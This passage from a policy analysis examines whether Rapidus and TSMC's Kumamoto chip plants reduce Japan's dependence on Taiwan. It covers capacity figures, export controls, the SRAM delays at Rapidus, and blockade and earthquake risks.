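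If American companies had important products made in Chitose, Washington would seem to have one more reason to keep Japan's trade open and its factories safe, and Tokyo would probably get more of a hearing on chip policy. But Japan's equipment makers already give it a stronger claim on American support. Tokyo Electron has nearly 100% of the world market for the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern in EUV production lines, according to CSIS. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need such machines, and Rapidus would have to succeed for many years before it was as hard to replace.

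Daishiro Yamagiwa, who heads the governing party's group on chip strategy, has said that Rapidus might one day manufacture in the United States. Manufacturing there would help Rapidus win American customers, but those customers would then depend less on Japan.

### Dependence on American and Dutch technology

Critics can also object that Rapidus swaps dependence on Taiwan for dependence on other countries. Its process comes from IBM and its EUV machines from ASML. Its customers will design their chips with software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. *Rapidus taps Cadence AI agents to speed 2nm chip design* (Wang, 2026) reports that Rapidus is building Cadence's AI agents into its design platform. The next node may tie Rapidus more closely to ASML. Imec, a Belgian research institute and Rapidus partner, says that printing the finest layers of a 1.4nm chip in a single exposure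 requires ASML's newest and most powerful type of EUV machine.

The objection is partly mistaken, because TSMC also relies on ASML and American design software, so a Japanese company that buys chips from TSMC already depends on them indirectly. Buying from Rapidus instead would end the company's dependence on Taiwan but add one on IBM. A blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries at once, whereas Rapidus could go on making chips for a while if ASML stopped delivering machines, although it could not expand and would eventually run short of spare parts.

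American technology gives the US government a say in who may buy from Rapidus. The United States claims authority over some foreign-made chips if the manufacturer used American technology or software. In 2020 it used this authority to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei, although TSMC makes its chips mainly in Taiwan. Rapidus could hardly ignore a similar order, because it uses an IBM process.

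### How safe is it to depend on allies?

Supporters of Rapidus can reply that depending on allies is less risky than depending on Taiwan, which China might blockade. This argument is convincing for the supply of chips. The United States and the Netherlands have no obvious reason to shut down a Japanese plant, and doing so would hurt both countries, since their own companies need Japanese materials and equipment.

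Allies can still exploit dependence for other ends. In April 2025 the United States put an extra 25% tariff on imported cars, which are among Japan's most important exports, and did not exempt Japan despite the alliance. Japan obtained a lower rate only in the July deal, in which it promised $550 billion. Rapidus would face similar pressure if most of its customers were American.

Export controls are a harder case because Japan takes part in them. In July 2023, it began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The rules do not name China, but CSIS describes them as controls on China that roughly parallel the American ones.

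Restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China costs Japan sales in the world's largest market for it. The restrictions also give Chinese manufacturers more reason to buy from domestic suppliers, which may eventually compete with Japanese ones. China can also retaliate, as Japan learned from the rare earths episode of 2010. Keidanren argues that Japan should keep selling to China so that it has something to withhold. That argument applies to chipmaking equipment, since each machine Japan refuses to sell uses up some of that leverage.

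Japan benefits as a supplier to AI computing because the export controls make it harder for Chinese foundries to produce advanced AI chips. More of that work therefore stays with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which buy Japanese machines and materials. Rapidus may also face less Chinese competition, although it will probably have to do without Chinese AI companies as customers. The controls also give Tokyo some influence in Washington, because American restrictions would achieve much less if Chinese factories could buy Japanese equipment. This is the kind of indispensability envisaged in the 2020 doctrine, and it comes from companies that were selling worldwide long before Rapidus existed. So far Japan has used it mainly to support a policy that began in Washington.

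## Whether Rapidus or the Kumamoto plants reduce dependence on Taiwan

Rapidus may bring Japan influence in Washington, but the more direct argument for making chips at home is insurance against losing Taiwan's supply. The official case is that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips and a blockade or war would stop them, whereas a plant in Japan would keep running and its chips would meet Japanese needs. The claims about Taiwan are fairly solid, but those about the Japanese plants are harder to defend.

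### Taiwan's share and the risk of losing it

Taiwan made 60% of the world's logic chips at 10nm and below in 2023, and South Korea and the United States made the rest, according to METI figures reproduced by Akabane. Akira Amari, who oversaw the 2020 doctrine, has given a figure of 70–80%. Such estimates depend partly on which nodes are included. METI's figure includes nodes dating back to around 2016, and Taiwan's share of 3nm and 2nm chips alone is probably higher.

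METI's figure describes world production, not Japan's purchases. Most of the leading-edge chips Japan uses arrive inside phones and servers designed by foreign companies, or are in data centres abroad that serve Japanese users. If Taiwan's plants stopped, Japan would run short of these products, as would other countries. A Japanese foundry could help only if the foreign companies had already placed orders there.

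China claims Taiwan, has not ruled out force, and has rehearsed blockades in exercises around the island. A blockade could stop chip production without damaging any factories, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and chip plants need constant power. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a blockade is. The loss would be so large that even a low probability justifies paying for some protection, provided the plants in Japan would supply it.

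### What each plant is due to make

TSMC originally planned to make 6nm and 12nm chips at its second Kumamoto plant. In February 2026 it switched to 3nm, a change its chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed to soaring demand for AI, according to Tseng and Shih's *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (2026). Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said the change would "contribute significantly to Japan's industrial development and economic security", according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026).

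METI approved the new plan on 16 October 2026, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The plant is to process 6,000 wafers per month at 3nm from December 2028, instead of 48,000 at 6nm to 12nm. The old plan also included 40nm chips, which accounted for another 15,000 wafers according to METI's 2024 summary. METI attributes the cut in volume to the move to higher-performance products. It also approved a change at the first plant, which will drop 12nm to 16nm chips and make 45,000 wafers per month at 22nm to 28nm. The earlier plan for that plant was 55,000 wafers per month across both ranges.

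Taiwan's government gave a different figure for the second plant, 15,000 wafers per month, when it approved the 3nm plan in March. The two numbers probably refer to different stages, since METI has approved only the first phase and Newtalk新聞 reports that TSMC intends to add capacity if Japan provides more support.

Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers per month and reach about 25,000 within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*.

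| | Kumamoto 1 | Kumamoto 2 | Rapidus, Chitose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | JASM (TSMC about 86.5%; Sony, Denso and Toyota the rest) | JASM | Japanese state (59% of capital, 11.5% of votes) and private shareholders |
| Node | 22–28nm | 3nm | 2nm |
| Planned wafers per month | 45,000 | 6,000 in the first phase | 6,000, then about 25,000 |
| Start of production | Late 2024 | December 2028 | Second half of fiscal 2027; AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later |
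| Intended buyers | Mainly Japanese makers of cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics | Mainly Japanese customers under the 2024 plan; the switch to 3nm is aimed at AI demand | Mostly foreign companies, though the first chips are for cars and robots |

### Whether Rapidus can deliver

In November 2026, people familiar with the project said Rapidus could not yet make working SRAM (static random-access memory) at 2nm, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). SRAM is fast memory built into a logic chip, and an advanced chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, each storing one bit. They said Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule, which would put it at least several months behind.

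Rapidus has shown that its transistors work, but to make commercial processors it must also build them into SRAM memory cells, which Shilov describes as a considerably greater challenge. The transistors in a cell are among the smallest on the chip and have to match one another closely, or the cell can lose its data.

Rapidus replied that it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). The reply did not establish whether the memory cells work.

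Three weeks later, Rapidus postponed the AI chips, blaming rising customer requirements. TSMC also starts with easier products, so doing so is not a bad sign in itself. But Nikkei, as summarised by 环球网, also reported that Rapidus was struggling with the techniques for stable mass production and that its SRAM memory cells were well behind schedule. More demanding AI customers cannot explain those problems, and chips for cars and robots also need SRAM.

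Rapidus may well produce some 2nm chips by March 2028. Reaching 25,000 wafers per month a year later looks very unlikely, because it would need good yields and large orders at almost the same time. Atsuyoshi Koike, the company's president, has been more modest than the business plan. Japanese climbing routes are traditionally divided into ten stations, and when asked in February how far up the mountain Rapidus had climbed, he said it was still at the first, according to a METI briefing from April 2026.

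### Japanese capacity and TSMC's output

TSMC was on course to process about 180,000 wafers per month at 3nm and more than 80,000 at 2nm by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). The planned Japanese capacities are small compared with that combined total of roughly 260,000.

| Plant and stage | Wafers per month | Share of TSMC's 3nm and 2nm output |
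|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 2, first phase | 6,000 | 2.3% |
| Kumamoto 2, Taiwan's figure | 15,000 | 5.8% |
| Rapidus, at the start | 6,000 | 2.3% |
| Rapidus, after a year | 25,000 | 9.6% |

Even these shares overstate Japan's position, because they compare its future capacity with TSMC's present output. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 2nm capacity is on course to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would raise it from 80,000 wafers to about 231,000. Rapidus's 25,000 wafers would equal 31% of TSMC's 2nm output today but only 11% in 2028. Some forecasts put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 above 80,000, at 100,000 to 140,000 wafers, according to TrendForce.

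Japan, however, needs only enough chips for its own essential uses, not enough to replace TSMC. A processor for self-driving cars measuring 400 square millimetres, for example, would be large for a chip, but about 140 would fit on a wafer. If half of them worked, 6,000 wafers per month would provide about 5 million processors a year, compared with the roughly 8 million cars Japan builds. A 50% yield is a little below the 55–60% that Samsung had reportedly reached at 2nm in late 2025 (TrendForce, 2025), though Rapidus may take years to get there. On these rough numbers, volume is a smaller obstacle than the lack of Japanese products designed around such chips.

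### Who would use the chips

Akabane divides the supply chain into equipment and materials, chip design and manufacture, and final products. A new foundry gives equipment and materials companies another customer and gives makers of final products another supplier. Having all these companies at home is best for a country's security because trouble abroad can then do less damage.

Kumamoto does well by this standard. It buys from Japanese suppliers and sells to Japanese industries that ran short of chips in the early 2020s. Sony has built an image sensor factory next to it, and the surrounding island of Kyushu has many car and car-parts plants. Rapidus can also use Japanese equipment and materials, but its likely buyers are mostly American. Akabane therefore sees it as putting Japan in the middle of a chain that runs from ASML in the Netherlands to technology companies in the United States.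 Koike's description of the customer talks supports this view, since most of the companies are foreign and mainly want chips for high-performance computing, AI and robotics.

One weakness in the argument is that Japan buys servers and phones from those American companies. If Rapidus kept Nvidia supplied during a crisis, some of the chips would presumably come back to Japan in finished products. But Japanese buyers would have to compete for those products with other buyers, probably including the US government.

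Akabane's own reply is that Rapidus could still strengthen a domestic supply chain by specialising in processors to meet future demand for self-driving vehicles, since Japan remains competitive in cars. Akabane presents this as a hypothesis for further research. METI is more confident. In its April 2026 briefing, it expects AI to spread from data centres into robots, cars, drones and factory equipment, and forecasts a market of about ¥60 trillion for AI robots by 2040. METI wants to create Japanese demand by helping companies work out what a machine needs and then design chips for it. In the same briefing, it calls the shortage of chip designers an urgent problem.

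Japan already has at least one user of 2nm chips, Fujitsu. In February 2026 the American company Broadcom began shipping them to Fujitsu for MONAKA, a server processor due in 2027. But TSMC makes these chips, and Fujitsu's reported interest in Rapidus concerns a later 1.4nm processor.

The December postponement makes cars and robots more important, since Rapidus now plans to make chips for them first. Japanese carmakers may not buy these chips, however, because they test chips for years before putting them in vehicles, expect supply to last at least a decade, and don't need 2nm for many functions. Robots may be an easier market to enter, but the volumes are smaller for now. The argument from future demand is plausible for the 2030s, but it is a weak reason to expect much protection before then.

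TSMC's decision to make 3nm chips at the second Kumamoto plant also changes the comparison with Rapidus. Akabane mentions the plan for more advanced chips there, but judges Kumamoto favourably on the basis of chips from 12nm to 28nm. That judgement still applies to the first plant. The second will serve much the same market as Rapidus, and TSMC changed the plan because of AI demand, which is largely American. The contrast is now mostly between the first Kumamoto plant, which serves Japanese industry, and two leading-edge projects whose main customers are likely to be abroad.

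Together, the revised plans for the two plants remove all the capacity JASM intended for nodes from 6nm to 16nm. Chips in this range go into products such as driver-assistance systems and network equipment, and Japanese companies will have to keep buying them abroad, largely from Taiwan. For cars and machinery in the next few years, the 48,000 wafers originally planned might have reduced dependence on Taiwan more than 6,000 wafers at 3nm will.

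### What TSMC keeps in Taiwan

A factory in Kumamoto or Hokkaido would be outside a blockade of Taiwan, but its ability to keep operating without Taiwan depends on who controls its technology and the steps before and after production. Whether Japan benefits depends on whose chips the factory makes.

The semiconductor consultant Takashi Yunokami, whose 2023 criticism Akabane cites, argued that Kumamoto would not make Japan's supply more resilient because TSMC would still design and make the masks in Taiwan and test and package the chips there. Each chip design needs its own set of masks. If mask production or testing and packaging is available only in Taiwan, the Kumamoto factory cannot deliver new products on its own.

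The objection has become somewhat weaker. TSMC is expanding its advanced packaging, chip design and image sensor work in Japan, according to Wang's *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (2026). Rapidus avoids much of the packaging problem because it plans to make and package chips at the same site in Chitose. Its trial packaging line was fully running by April 2026, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026).

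Taiwan also limits what TSMC may build abroad. Taiwanese officials describe an "N-2" rule, under which overseas plants should stay two generations behind the newest technology at home. The Kumamoto plan fits this rule, since 3nm production is due to start there in December 2028, and TrendForce reports that TSMC expects to mass-produce 1.4nm chips, two generations ahead, in Taiwan in the second half of that year. As long as the rule stands, no TSMC plant in Japan will make the newest chips. Rapidus is Japan's only attempt to make them under its own control, although on its current schedule it would be one generation behind by late 2028.

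### A blockade of Taiwan

If a blockade of Taiwan stopped shipments but TSMC's staff could still work, the first Kumamoto plant would probably keep running. JASM buys its wafers mainly from Japanese suppliers and could still use the masks already in the factory, though replacement masks and new designs would be harder to get. Finished wafers that normally go to Taiwan for packaging would have to go elsewhere, but many companies outside Taiwan can package 22nm to 28nm chips. Japanese carmakers with existing contracts could therefore expect to receive most of their orders.

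The second plant could keep running too, though its 3nm chips may need more complex packaging than other companies can readily provide. TSMC has promised only to discuss extra supplies for Japanese customers, so much of the output might go to foreign AI companies that had booked it.

Rapidus would depend least on Taiwan for production, but few Japanese companies could switch to it in time. A chip designed for TSMC would need substantial redesign, then new masks, months of processing and more testing, which could easily take more than a year. Rapidus would protect its existing customers, and foreign companies with contracts would be served first along with any Japanese ones. The state's golden share covers takeovers and technology sales, but does not appear to let the government decide who gets the chips.

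Japan could also turn to other suppliers, such as Samsung. METI's April briefing cites reports that Samsung's Texas plant could reach more than 50,000 wafers per month at 2nm, twice Rapidus's target, if it finds enough customers. But American companies would also bid for that capacity, and moving a design to Samsung quickly would be no easier than moving it to Rapidus.

### The loss of TSMC's engineers and headquarters

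A war or occupation could interrupt shipments and also cut Kumamoto off from the people in Taiwan who develop its processes, maintain its software and solve its production problems. Under the 2024 plan for the second plant, about 500 of its 1,700 staff would come from Taiwan. Staff from Taiwan who were already in Japan could probably keep the first plant running for some time, because its technology is more than a decade old and Japanese engineers can learn to run it. Keeping a 3nm line running without TSMC's headquarters would be much harder, and improving it might be impossible.

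If China took control of Taiwan, it could also try to direct the management of TSMC, which owns about 86.5% of JASM. Japan would presumably seize the plants or place them under separate management rather than accept this. Either step would keep the buildings and machines under Japanese control but would not replace the missing expertise.

Rapidus's clearest advantage over Kumamoto is its independence from TSMC. Its process comes from IBM, its engineers trained in New York, and its managers don't report to anyone in Taiwan. If TSMC ceased to function as a company, Japan would still have people who knew how to make 2nm chips, provided Rapidus had learned to make them by then. Even a small plant with mediocre yields would be a valuable base for expansion, although expanding it would take years and require more machines from ASML.

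### An earthquake

An earthquake hit Kumamoto in July 2026 and affected progress on the second plant. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, acknowledged this at a Taiwan–Japan chip forum, according to 三立新聞網's *台積JASM二廠興建受大震影響？* (2026). Serious earthquakes in the area in 2016 also stopped Sony's image sensor plant for weeks. Hokkaido is at risk too, and an earthquake not far from Chitose in September 2018 blacked out almost the whole island.

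Japan and Taiwan both have frequent earthquakes, but producing chips in both countries spreads the risk because one earthquake is very unlikely to stop plants in both. The distance between Kumamoto and Rapidus's site in Chitose, nearly 1,500 kilometres, also makes it less likely that one earthquake would stop production at both sites, though some critics object that Rapidus is too far from the chip industry in Kyushu.

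However, the Japanese plants cannot replace one another's output. Carmakers that lost their 28nm chips from Kumamoto could not get them from Rapidus and would have to turn to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, where many of their orders went before. A design for Rapidus's 2nm process would not work on Kumamoto's 3nm line, and no other plant runs the same process as Rapidus. After an earthquake in Japan, TSMC's factories in Taiwan would be the most useful backup for JASM's customers.
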